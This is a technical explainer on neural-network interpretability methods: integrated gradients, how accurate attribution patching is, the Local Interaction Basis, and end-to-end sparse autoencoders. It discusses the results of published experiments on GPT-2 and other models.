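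IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where F is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

For y = min(x, 1), with baseline 0 and x = 3, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 0 afterwards. The average slope is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 = 1, which matches the change in y from ablating x to 0.

The method satisfies six axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one entry and the outputs differ, that entry has a nonzero attribution.
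- Dummy: an entry that the function does not depend on has an attribution of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function give the same attributions.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sums of their attributions.
- Symmetry: two entries that can swap places without changing the function have equal attributions if their values are equal in both the input and the baseline.

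Activation times gradient fails the sensitivity axiom, as the saturation example shows. It also fails completeness whenever the errors in its estimates do not cancel out.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only averages of gradients along paths can satisfy the axioms of implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, relying on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks as claimed, because it assumes that the cost never falls when someone's demand rises, whereas a network's output can fall when an input rises. They restored the result by adding an axiom. The taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

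Even with the axioms, how credit is divided is partly a matter of convention. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders, assigns half to each.

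In the redundancy example, the attributions depend on the path. If both features rise from 0 to 1 together, each has slope 1 for half the path, so each receives an attribution of 0.5. If x₁ rises alone while x₂ stays at 1, x₁ receives 0, which matches its ablation effect. A joint path divides the output among the features, while a separate path for each feature approximates the effect of removing only that feature.

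Sundararajan and colleagues report that averaging gradients along a path takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per input, compared with one for the simple estimate. Using a separate path for each component multiplies this by the number of components. Zero is also a less obvious baseline for a whole activation than for a latent. A latent is often zero, but the network doesn't normally produce a residual stream of all zeros, so the average may include gradients at activations that never occur.

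Bushnaq and colleagues use integrated gradients to measure how strongly a feature in one layer influences each feature in the next. They skip the integral for functions such as ReLU, because scaling the whole input of a ReLU by α scales its output by α and leaves the slope unchanged. This works only if the layer outputs zero when its input is zero, so they fold in the biases.

Treating a bias as an input can change the attributions, though. For example, min(x, 1) can be written as min(x, b) with b = 1. If x and b shrink to zero together along a straight line from (3, 1), b is the smaller value all along the line, so the whole output is attributed to b and none to x. The shortcut is exact for this path, but the attributions no longer measure the effect of removing x alone.

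### Attribution patching against real interventions

Kramár and colleagues were the first to systematically compare attribution patching with exact patching, using Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by the effects that attribution patching estimated, ran exact patching in that order, and counted the runs needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching random groups of components. Overestimating a component's effect wasted only one run, so the main problem was important components ranked too low.

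Many of these were the queries and keys from which attention heads compute their scores, and saturation seemed to be the cause. Kramár and colleagues fixed the problem by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only from that point on. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

They traced other misses to cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect part is −9.9, a 10% error, the estimated total is 0.1, which is ten times too small. To fix this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which requires an additional backward pass per layer.

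This comparison was about how components rank. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured errors in the size of the estimates on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, they divided the average error by the range of the true effects. In the indirect-object task below, a model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to".

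| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | too costly |

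The one-step correction adds the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. This term accounts for how the slope changes and needs one more backward pass. If δ is too large, the correction can overshoot, as it did on Pythia-410M. Splitting the change into five steps fixed this. Integrated gradients with a separate path for each attention head would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on the larger models.

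On factual recall prompts in Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients and the multi-step correction both stop near 41% error, and it is unclear why. By completeness, integrated gradients along a component's own path must give the exact effect with enough steps, and the multi-step correction should converge to it too. The prompts replaced a word with a random token, which is a harsher change than swapping two names, but that alone does not explain why the two methods end up with the same error.

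Such errors can leave an important component out of an explanation. One attention head in GPT-2 detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest effect on the indirect-object task. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.17 instead of 0.77 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who examined only the top 20 would have missed it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

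Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the later layers, not the patched component. The curvature of the whole later network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so removing one suspected nonlinearity may not help much. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared GPT-2 with a version retrained to work without LayerNorm and found that attribution patching on the residual stream was about equally accurate in both.

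The estimates are much better for SAE latents, at least in the one setting Zhang and Wang tested. They compared estimated and true effects for about 2,500 latents with a measurable effect at each of two layers of GPT-2, again on the indirect-object task, and found a correlation above 0.999 at both layers. A single latent usually changes the activation only a little, so a linear approximation is less likely to be far off. But a few large effects can dominate a correlation, and this test doesn't measure redundancy, because Zhang and Wang also computed the true effects by patching one latent at a time.

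Estimated effects can agree closely with exact effects in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them in two robot-control models. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, where it was not statistically significant.

A few exact measurements can reveal such a failure and sometimes repair it. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They patched a representative sample of neurons exactly, shifted all other estimates by the sample's median error, and used the remaining runs to check the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative,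 because a shift based on the largest estimates alone increased the error in eight of nine settings.

A component's error also tends to recur across prompts, so averaging over a large dataset may not remove it. For factual recall, Zhang and colleagues learned each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts and subtracted it from the head's average estimate on new ones. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On the indirect-object task, the same correction increased the error by 52% in one of the two models, probably because the heads had been measured mainly on prompts where their estimates were large.

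## What does a joint decomposition of activations and gradients find?

PCA on activations can pick out directions that vary a lot but have no effect on later layers. PCA on gradients can pick out directions to which later layers are very sensitive, even though the activations never change along them. The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) combines the two methods.

In the three-neuron network that approximated x², a PCA on gradients finds the one direction that affects the output, while a PCA on activations misses it. The gradients must not be centred first, because they are the same on every input and subtracting the mean would leave only zeros. In deeper networks the gradients differ between inputs, and the PCA ranks directions by the average squared slope of the output along each one.

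### How LIB builds its basis

Bushnaq and colleagues apply the following steps to each layer they want to analyse:

1. Subtract the mean activation and run PCA over the dataset.
2. Drop components with near-zero variance and divide the others by their standard deviations, so that all have variance 1. This step is known as whitening.
3. On every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to the whitened activation. Stack these Jacobians into one tall matrix, with a row for each pair of an input and a next-layer feature and a column for each whitened direction.
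4. Take the singular value decomposition of this matrix. It gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the next layer responds to changes along it, averaged over the data.
5. Rotate the activations onto these directions, drop those with near-zero singular values, and multiply each of the others by its singular value.

The whole transformation is linear:

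f = Λ^½ V D^−½ U (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation, U is the rotation onto the principal components, and D contains their variances. V is the second rotation, and Λ^½ contains the singular values divided by the square root of the number of inputs.

Step 3 requires the next layer's features, so the procedure runs backwards from the last layer. No layer follows the last one, so it gets only a centred PCA without rescaling. A variant called the global interaction basis replaces the Jacobian to the next layer with the Jacobian to the last one. The two versions gave similar results, and Bushnaq and colleagues concentrated on the local one because it takes less compute.

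Even the local version takes a lot of computation for transformers. An activation at one token position can affect later positions, so the full Jacobian has entries for every pair of positions. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid computing all of them by multiplying a next-layer feature's value at each position by a random +1 or −1, adding the results, and taking the gradient of the sum. When they square this gradient, the cross terms between positions cancel on average. One random combination per text was enough, and spare computing time was better used on more text than on more combinations.

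### Two coordinates

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates, x₁ with variance 100 and x₂ with variance 1, and the next layer computes y = x₂. PCA ranks x₁ first because it accounts for 99% of the variance. LIB whitens the coordinates to z₁ = x₁/10 and z₂ = x₂. The Jacobian of y with respect to (z₁, z₂) is (0, 1) on every input, so z₁ has a singular value of zero and LIB drops it.

Now suppose the next layer computes y = x₁ + x₂. In whitened coordinates this is 10z₁ + z₂, so the Jacobian is (10, 1) on every input. A matrix with identical rows has only one nonzero singular value, here √101 ≈ 10.05 after averaging, so one direction remains. The activation along it is (10z₁ + z₂)/√101, and multiplying by the singular value gives x₁ + x₂. LIB drops the perpendicular combination, z₁ − 10z₂, even though y depends on both coordinates.

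Whitening also makes the result independent of the units of each coordinate. If you multiply x₂ by 100 and divide the weight that reads it by 100, the network computes the same function. PCA would then rank x₂ first, but LIB would still return x₁ + x₂. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) proves that the global version of LIB gives the same result under any invertible linear change of coordinates, apart from the signs of the axes and ties between singular values. This is useful in the residual stream, where the coordinate axes are arbitrary.

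LIB can also distinguish the two networks in the colour-and-shape example, which no activation-only method can do. If the four objects are equally common, whitening leaves two coordinates, s for colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and t for shape (+1 for square, −1 for circle). Network A outputs colour and shape separately, and LIB keeps two directions for it. Network B responds only to red squares. Its gradient with respect to (s, t) is (1, 1) on red squares and zero on the other objects, so LIB keeps only the direction s + t.

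Neither answer gives exactly the features we want. Network A's two singular values are equal, so any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane fits equally well. The decomposition picks out colour and shape only if one output is stronger than the other. For network B, s + t is 2 on a red square, 0 on a red circle or a blue square, and −2 on a blue circle. This is the right direction, but the feature that B computes is active only on red squares.

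### The theory of degenerate directions

LIB grew out of a theory about weights. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues start from the observation that many different settings of a network's weights produce the same outputs on its training data. They call such a network degenerate, and argue that a description unaffected by these alternatives should be easier to interpret. They identify three sources of degeneracy:

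- Some combination of a layer's activations is always zero. The next layer's weights for that combination can then change without any effect.
- No output depends on some combination of the values that enter a layer's neurons. To a first approximation, the weights that produce that combination can then change freely.
- Several ReLU neurons are active on exactly the same inputs. They then act together as a linear map, so the network could mix them and undo the mixing in the next weight matrix.

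The interaction basis removes the first two by dropping directions with zero variance and zero singular value. It does nothing about synchronised neurons.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues find the degenerate directions using the second derivatives of a loss that compares a changed network's outputs with the original's. The derivative of an output with respect to one weight is a·g, where a is the activation that the weight multiplies and g is the derivative of the output with respect to the value the weight feeds into. The second derivative of the loss for two weights in the same layer is therefore the average of a·a′·g·g′ over the data, where a′ and g′ are the same quantities for the second weight. Computing this for every pair of weights in a large network is impractical, so they assume that this average equals the average of a·a′ times the average of g·g′, and that different layers are independent.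 This leaves one matrix for the activations and one for the gradients.

The first assumption discards information about which gradients occur with which activations. For network B, we need this information to know that the gradient is nonzero only on red squares.

If all layers are linear, the gradients are the same on every input and nothing is lost. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues prove that LIB then makes the interactions diagonal, so each feature affects only one feature in the next layer. There is no such proof for nonlinear networks, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe the choice of basis as a guess.

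### Interaction graphs

To test this guess, Bushnaq and colleagues turn the decomposition into an interaction graph. Its nodes are the features in each layer, and its edges are the integrated-gradient attributions between features in adjacent layers. The researchers take the root mean square of the attributions over the data, because positive and negative effects would cancel in a plain average.

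They then remove edges, starting with the weakest, and count how many the network needs to stay close to its original performance. To remove the edge from feature j to feature i, they run the layer with j set to zero, keep only the resulting value of i, and take all other features from a normal run. The count should be small if the basis matches the structure of the computation. It is only reliable if edge strength is a good guide to importance, since an important edge with a low score would be removed too early.

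### Modular addition

The first test used small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Networks often solve this task by representing the inputs as sines and cosines of several frequencies, combining these into sines and cosines of the sum, and reading the answer from those. Researchers therefore know roughly what the features should be. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and compared LIB with PCA.

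They inspected the first 25 features in the middle layer of each model and counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. PCA had about 14 such features across the five models, and LIB had 3. This was a rough count by eye, and LIB's advantage is partly built in, since it chooses directions by their effect on the next layer. But the PCA count suggests that the residual stream of a trained network contains directions with noticeable variance that the next layer doesn't use. PCA also had many irrelevant features in the last layer before the output, but running PCA after the final matrix multiplication is a simpler remedy there.

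LIB was not consistently better at separating the frequencies. Bushnaq and colleagues took the ten most important features in each layer and counted those for which a single wave accounted for over 90% of the variance:

| | Model 0 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 |

The whole advantage comes from model 4. PCA may do well here because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs. If the network also gives them perpendicular directions and different strengths, PCA can separate them without gradients.

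The interactions were somewhat sparser with LIB than with PCA. To keep 99.9% accuracy, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention module in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. In model 0, LIB needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, while the global variant needed 131 and 82. After some tuning, a clustering algorithm grouped the features mostly by frequency in one hand-picked model, but it did not do so reliably.

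### Animals and vehicles

LIB did best on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The classifiers had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and reached only 46.6% to 48.4% accuracy, compared with about 41% for logistic regression on the pixels. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of layers in all five models. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues examined in detail, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

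LIB also found a single direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. The direction in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole model when its output probabilities were added up within each category. AUROC is the probability that a random image from one category gets a higher score than a random image from the other.

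In a test of this interpretation, setting the direction on each image to its average value for the image's true category (animal or vehicle) raised the model's accuracy over the ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%. This intervention gives the network part of the answer, since identifying an image as an animal helps rule out classes such as "truck". The improvement shows that later computation uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles, but not that this is the direction's only function.

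This second question matters because the category accounts for only 54% of the variance along the direction. The rest may be noise, or it may carry information that helps with other distinctions. If overwriting it reduced accuracy, the gain from supplying the correct label could have hidden the loss. A stricter test would set the direction to its average value for the category the network predicts, which adds no outside information. A fall in accuracy would then suggest that the remaining variance is useful.

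### GPT-2

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied LIB to GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Midway through the model, a token's position in the text accounted for about 97% of the variance in the first four directions. The first direction marked the initial token, the second rose steadily with position, and the other two rose and fell in waves. PCA found much the same features.

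Most of the other directions were hard to interpret. One had its highest values mainly on "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and its lowest mainly on the token "cos", but neither pattern explained its intermediate values. Another often responded to the first token of surnames and brand names, with many exceptions. Overall, the LIB features were no more interpretable than PCA features. Subjectively, the researchers found SAE features easier to interpret than either.

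In both bases, 80% to 95% of the edges could be removed before the loss increased by 0.1. LIB was slightly sparser in some early attention layers and most MLP layers, but the results were noisy. Two sets of 768 features have about 590,000 possible edges between them, so about 59,000 would remain after removing 90%. The researchers consider 0.1 a fairly large increase in loss and used it only to compare the two bases.

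More data might make the GPT-2 graph a little sparser. For GPT-2 they computed Jacobians on 512,000 tokens, which took about 24 GPU-hours. For TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on simple stories, they used 10 million tokens, and LIB was consistently sparser than PCA in attention and MLP layers. But they judged that a similar improvement on GPT-2 would still leave its graph too dense to analyse in detail.

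### Superposition and averages

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB fails on language models because it cannot return more directions than a layer has dimensions. If the model uses superposition, no such basis can give each feature its own direction.

LIB cannot recover the five features of the pentagon from the toy models. Suppose the features are equally common, their directions are 72 degrees apart in a plane, only one is active at a time, and the next layer has one ReLU neuron for each. When a feature is active, the gradient of its neuron points along the feature's direction, so the individual gradients reveal all five directions. But the sum of the gradients' squared components is the same along every axis in the plane, so the singular values are equal and LIB returns two arbitrary perpendicular directions. PCA cannot recover the features either, because the activations also have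 equal variance in every direction.

A second problem with averaging is that rarity counts against a feature twice, once in the variance and once in the average gradient. This would remain true even if every feature had its own dimension. Suppose a feature is 1 on one token in 10,000 and 0 otherwise, and a ReLU neuron in the next layer responds to it with slope 1 only when it is active. The feature's standard deviation is about 0.01, so its slope in whitened coordinates is 0.01 when it is active and zero on all other tokens. The root mean square of this slope over the data is only 0.0001, whereas a feature with standard deviation 1 and a constant slope of 1 would have a singular value of 1.

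LIB would rank the rare feature near the bottom but not drop it, because its singular value is small but not zero. Many other rare features have similarly small singular values, so the SVD can easily mix them. Sampling makes this worse, because a feature that is active on one token in 100,000 would appear about five times in the 512,000 tokens used for GPT-2's Jacobians.

Later work on weights provides evidence that low-ranked directions can matter. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use K-FAC, the same approximation that splits second derivatives into an activation part and a gradient part. For each MLP weight matrix W, they compute the eigenvectors vⱼ of the incoming activations' covariance, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of the outgoing gradients' covariance, with eigenvalues λᵢ. They then write

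W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

and rank each component by λᵢμⱼ, an estimate of how sharply the loss curves when that part of the weights changes.

At the MLP input in layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, the half of the directions with the lowest average curvature were 23.1% more active on passages the model had memorised than on other text, while the top tenth were 26% more active on the other text. The loss curves sharply along some direction for each memorised passage, but that direction differs between passages, so the average curvature along each one is low. For example, if 1,000 passages each have a curvature of 100 along a separate direction and none along the others, the average along each direction is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 on every passage would have an average ten times as high.

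This comparison is weaker evidence about whether gradients help in choosing directions, because Merullo and colleagues used the eigenvectors of the activation covariance (uncentred principal components) as their axes, and gradients affected only the order. Their editing experiment used both sets of eigenvectors. They kept the components with the highest estimated curvature and removed the rest, which greatly reduced the model's recitation of memorised text. Logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text held up, but arithmetic and recall of facts consistently got worse. A joint decomposition that keeps only the components that rank highest on average can therefore lose computation that the model needs for particular tasks.

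### Joint decompositions without a single average

One way to avoid the averaging problem is to look for parts that matter on only some inputs. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, train a set of directions in weight space so that as few of them as possible are needed on each input. A direction that matters on only a few inputs can then still count as a component. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) also uses the loss gradients of individual samples to look for directions in weight space that are each active on a subset of inputs.

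Another option is to keep working with activity but remove the limit on the number of directions. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander and Alaoui (2026) calculated how much each hidden neuron contributes to the output and trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions instead of the activations. Two inputs with similar activations can then have different codes if the neurons affect the output differently. In image classifiers, they found that contributions become sparser and occupy more dimensions in later layers, and that positive and negative effects on the output become less correlated. They also applied the method to models of the retina, where it identified combinations of model neurons that act together.

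*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) learns sparse activation features together with weight components, and describes each component by the features it reads and writes. The method produced components that researchers could interpret and edit in models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has roughly 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

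## What changes when a sparse autoencoder is trained on the model's output?

An SAE trained end to end has a large dictionary, unlike the Local Interaction Basis, and its training uses information about later layers, which a local SAE lacks. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* and tested it mainly on GPT-2 small.

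### Three losses

Let x be the activation at layer l, y the SAE's latents and x′ its reconstruction. The later layers turn x into the next-token probabilities p, and they turn x′ into p′. Braun and colleagues compare three losses:

- Local: ‖x − x′‖² + φ‖y‖₁
- End-to-end: KL(p′, p) + φ‖y‖₁
- End-to-end with downstream reconstruction: KL(p′, p) + φ‖y‖₁ + β/(L − l) · Σₖ ‖xₖ − xₖ′‖²

Here φ is the weight of the sparsity penalty and L is the number of layers. The sum in the third loss runs over the layers k after l, and xₖ and xₖ′ are the activations at layer k in the two runs. The weight β determines how much these downstream errors count. The network's own weights stay fixed.

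The second loss doesn't compare x′ with x, so the SAE can output any vector that the later layers turn into the right predictions. The third loss also leaves out the error at layer l, but it compares the two runs at later layers.

### Errors that the output ignores

A small reconstruction error d = x′ − x changes the logits by about Jd, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to x. The KL divergence is zero at d = 0 and can never be negative, so it has no linear term there. The leading term is quadratic:

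KL ≈ ½ dᵀJᵀFJd, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

The matrix diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a change z in the logits, zᵀFz equals Σ pᵢzᵢ² − (Σ pᵢzᵢ)², which is the variance of the changes with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the same number to every logit gives a variance of zero and leaves the probabilities unchanged. To this order, an error incurs no penalty if it leaves all logits unchanged or shifts them all equally.

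With only two possible tokens, the KL divergence is about ½p(1 − p) times the squared error in the logit difference, where p is the probability the model gives one of the tokens. If that error is 0.4, the KL divergence is about ½ × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.02 at p = 0.5, but only about ½ × 0.0099 × 0.16 ≈ 0.0008 at p = 0.99, which is about 25 times smaller. End-to-end training therefore penalizes the SAE's errors only slightly where the model is confident, for the same reason that gradients of the loss are small there.

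If gₜ is the gradient of log pₜ with respect to x, the KL divergence is also about half the probability-weighted average of (gₜ · d)² over the possible next tokens t. The local loss depends only on the size of an error, while the end-to-end loss also depends on how sensitive the prediction for that input is to the error's direction. Unlike LIB, an end-to-end SAE does not average these sensitivities over the dataset before it learns its directions, although a rare feature still contributes little to its total loss.

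An end-to-end SAE can leave out x₃, the unused entry in the first section's example, without increasing the output error. Representing x₃ would only raise the sparsity penalty.

Combinations such as "red square" are harder. Suppose an SAE is trained on the output of each network in the colour-and-shape example, with a weak sparsity penalty and the SAE's offset fixed at zero. Network B responds only to red squares, so a single "red square" latent reproduces its output and matches what it computes. The SAE needs no latent for the other three objects. Network A outputs colour and shape separately, so its SAE needs a "red" latent for red circles and a "square" latent for blue squares. A red square could use both, but a third latent along (1, 0, 1, 0) gives the same output at a lower penalty, so the SAE does better by adding it and turning the other two off for red squares. The sparsity penalty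 therefore still determines how the latents divide up the information that the KL term requires the reconstruction to keep.

### The experiment on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues concentrated on the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 46,080 latents at the start, 60 for every dimension, and they trained it on 400,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They varied the sparsity penalty and then picked one SAE of each kind so that the loss increases were similar:

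| | L0 | Live latents | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream term | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

For a similar increase in loss, the local SAE needed about twice as many active latents per token (L0) as the end-to-end SAE with the downstream term, and 2.5 times as many as the plain end-to-end SAE. At equal L0 between 50 and 300, the loss increase from each end-to-end SAE was less than 45% of the local SAE's.

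The advantage also appeared at layers 2 and 10, though it was smaller at layer 10. The next table gives the loss increase of SAEs with roughly similar L0, with the L0 in brackets:

| Layer | Local | End-to-end | With downstream term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

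The numbers of live latents are weaker evidence. Among the layer 6 SAEs in this second table, the plain end-to-end SAE had 25,000 live latents and the local one had 21,000. Braun and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate reduces the number of live latents for every kind of SAE.

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training, because each step has to run the later layers and pass gradients back through them. Using more compute for local SAEs, through a dictionary with 100 latents per dimension or twice as much training text, did not noticeably improve them or close the gap with end-to-end SAEs.

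Braun and colleagues used automated interpretability scoring to check that the better numbers did not come with less interpretable latents. One language model describes a latent from texts that activate it strongly, another uses the description to predict the latent's values on further texts, and the score measures how accurate the predictions are. On about 200 latents per SAE, the variant with the downstream term scored about the same as local SAEs with similar L0. Compared with local SAEs with a similar loss increase, it scored higher at layers 2 and 6, by 0.08 and 0.10, and about the same at layer 10. These local SAEs had roughly twice the L0, so their lower scores may be due to their denser codes. The variant without the downstream term was not scored.

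Layer 10 also had a direction much like x₃. The layer's activations vary most along this direction, which mainly marks the first token in a text, where its values are extreme. At all other positions, the local SAE still reproduced the component along this direction faithfully, and it had a cluster of several hundred latents that pointed partly away from the direction. The SAE with the downstream term had almost none of these latents, and at positions after the first token, its output along the direction correlated only weakly with its input (r = 0.26).

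Braun and colleagues then replaced the component at those positions with its value from a different text. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.01, the lowest among the first 30 principal components. The component's exact value at those positions barely affects the model's predictions, yet the local SAE used part of its dictionary to represent it.

### Reaching the same output by another route

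The danger of end-to-end training is that x′ may produce the right predictions through a computation that the network does not normally perform on that text. Suppose the later layers compute a logit as max(x₁, x₂), where both entries are at least zero. They do so in two steps:

h₁ = x₁, h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), logit = h₁ + h₂

On some text the activation is (1, 0), so h is also (1, 0) and the logit is 1. If the SAE reconstructs the activation as (0, 1), h becomes (0, 1) and the logit is still 1. This reconstruction and the exact one both have zero KL divergence and the same sparsity penalty, so training could find either, depending on the SAE's random starting weights. But the (0, 1) reconstruction uses a part of the network that was inactive on the original input, so its latents describe a computation the model did not perform on that text.

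Something like this appears to happen in GPT-2. The plain end-to-end SAE at layer 6 had much larger errors at all later layers than the local SAE, although both increased the loss by similar amounts. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs from two random seeds and matched each latent with the closest one in the other dictionary. Local SAEs and those with the downstream term learned similar directions from both seeds, while plain end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones.

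Some of the error comes from the length of the reconstructions. After the first token, reconstructions at layer 6 had on average 92% of the original activation's length for the local SAE, 31% for the plain end-to-end SAE and 56% for the end-to-end SAE with the downstream term. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to each module's input, so a short vector in the right direction can have nearly the same effect as a long one. But later modules add outputs of normal size to the short vector, so these outputs make up a larger share of the residual stream than they otherwise would. Correcting for length greatly reduced the measured error of the end-to-end SAEs but did not change the overall pattern. Their reconstructions also pointed in less accurate directions than the local SAE's.

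These errors are too large for the quadratic formula above, which holds only near the original activation. The training loss is exact at any distance, so the SAE can learn to produce an activation far from the original that happens to give the same prediction.

The downstream term penalizes such detours. In the example, the two versions of h differ by (−1, 1), so the squared error at that layer is 2. In GPT-2, SAEs trained with this term had later-layer errors close to those of local SAEs. Their latents were also closer to those of local SAEs than they were without the term, although a separate group had no close match among the local latents.

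This repair brings back some of the original problem. An error at layer 6 carries through the residual stream to later layers unless another module cancels it, so the downstream term can penalise an SAE for leaving out x₃ even if no module reads it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage the SAE to learn less important features. They set its weight β to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but only 0.05 at layer 10, which may have made it easier for the layer 10 SAE to drop the unimportant direction. Raising β protects better against detours but makes it harder for the SAE to discard dataset features.

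### The Goodhart objection

Researchers already used the loss increase to judge SAEs trained on reconstruction. End-to-end training optimises almost the same quantity, so by Goodhart's law, a low loss increase is no longer independent evidence that the SAE found the right features.

Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for this directly. That is a good reason to include performance in the loss, but performance alone is not sufficient. Their experiment with seeds shows that two quite different dictionaries can preserve the output about equally well, and they cannot both be the network's own set of features.

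A small increase in loss is limited evidence of an SAE's quality, even when the SAE is trained in the usual way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose decoder directions could move only slightly from random starting values. The restricted versions came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs on cross-entropy and KL divergence, and sometimes did better. A test of end-to-end SAEs should therefore measure something other than how well they preserve the model's predictions.

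### How strongly the latents move the output

One such test is to push an activation along a latent's direction and see how much the predictions change. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, did this at layer 6 with all three kinds of SAE, using about 2 million tokens and latents that were not active in the text. They increased the length of the push from 0 to 101 (two real activations are about 82 apart on average) and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions.

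For SAEs with L0 near 30, local latents had the strongest effects on the output and plain end-to-end latents had the weakest, although end-to-end latents should have the strongest if their training finds the directions that matter most to the output. The difference between local latents and those trained with the downstream term shrank when activations were pushed further. All three kinds moved the output more than directions drawn uniformly at random from the whole space.

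Lee and Heimersheim suggest that plain end-to-end latents are spread more evenly over the space, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. GPT-2 reacts less to evenly spread directions. They also warn that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs explain more of the model's performance at the same L0. For every kind of SAE, latents had stronger effects when L0 was lower. A local SAE with the same loss increase as the end-to-end SAE would have a higher L0, so its latents would probably have weaker effects than the local latents tested.

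The difference in length might matter too. Plain end-to-end reconstructions are less than a third as long as real activations, so each latent makes up a larger share of the vector that LayerNorm rescales. Lee and Heimersheim added the directions to full-length activations, where an addition of the same size changes the rescaled vector less. They also tested latents outside the contexts in which they normally activate, so the test is a poor measure of what the latents do in those contexts. It does show that training on the output does not automatically produce directions with strong effects of their own.

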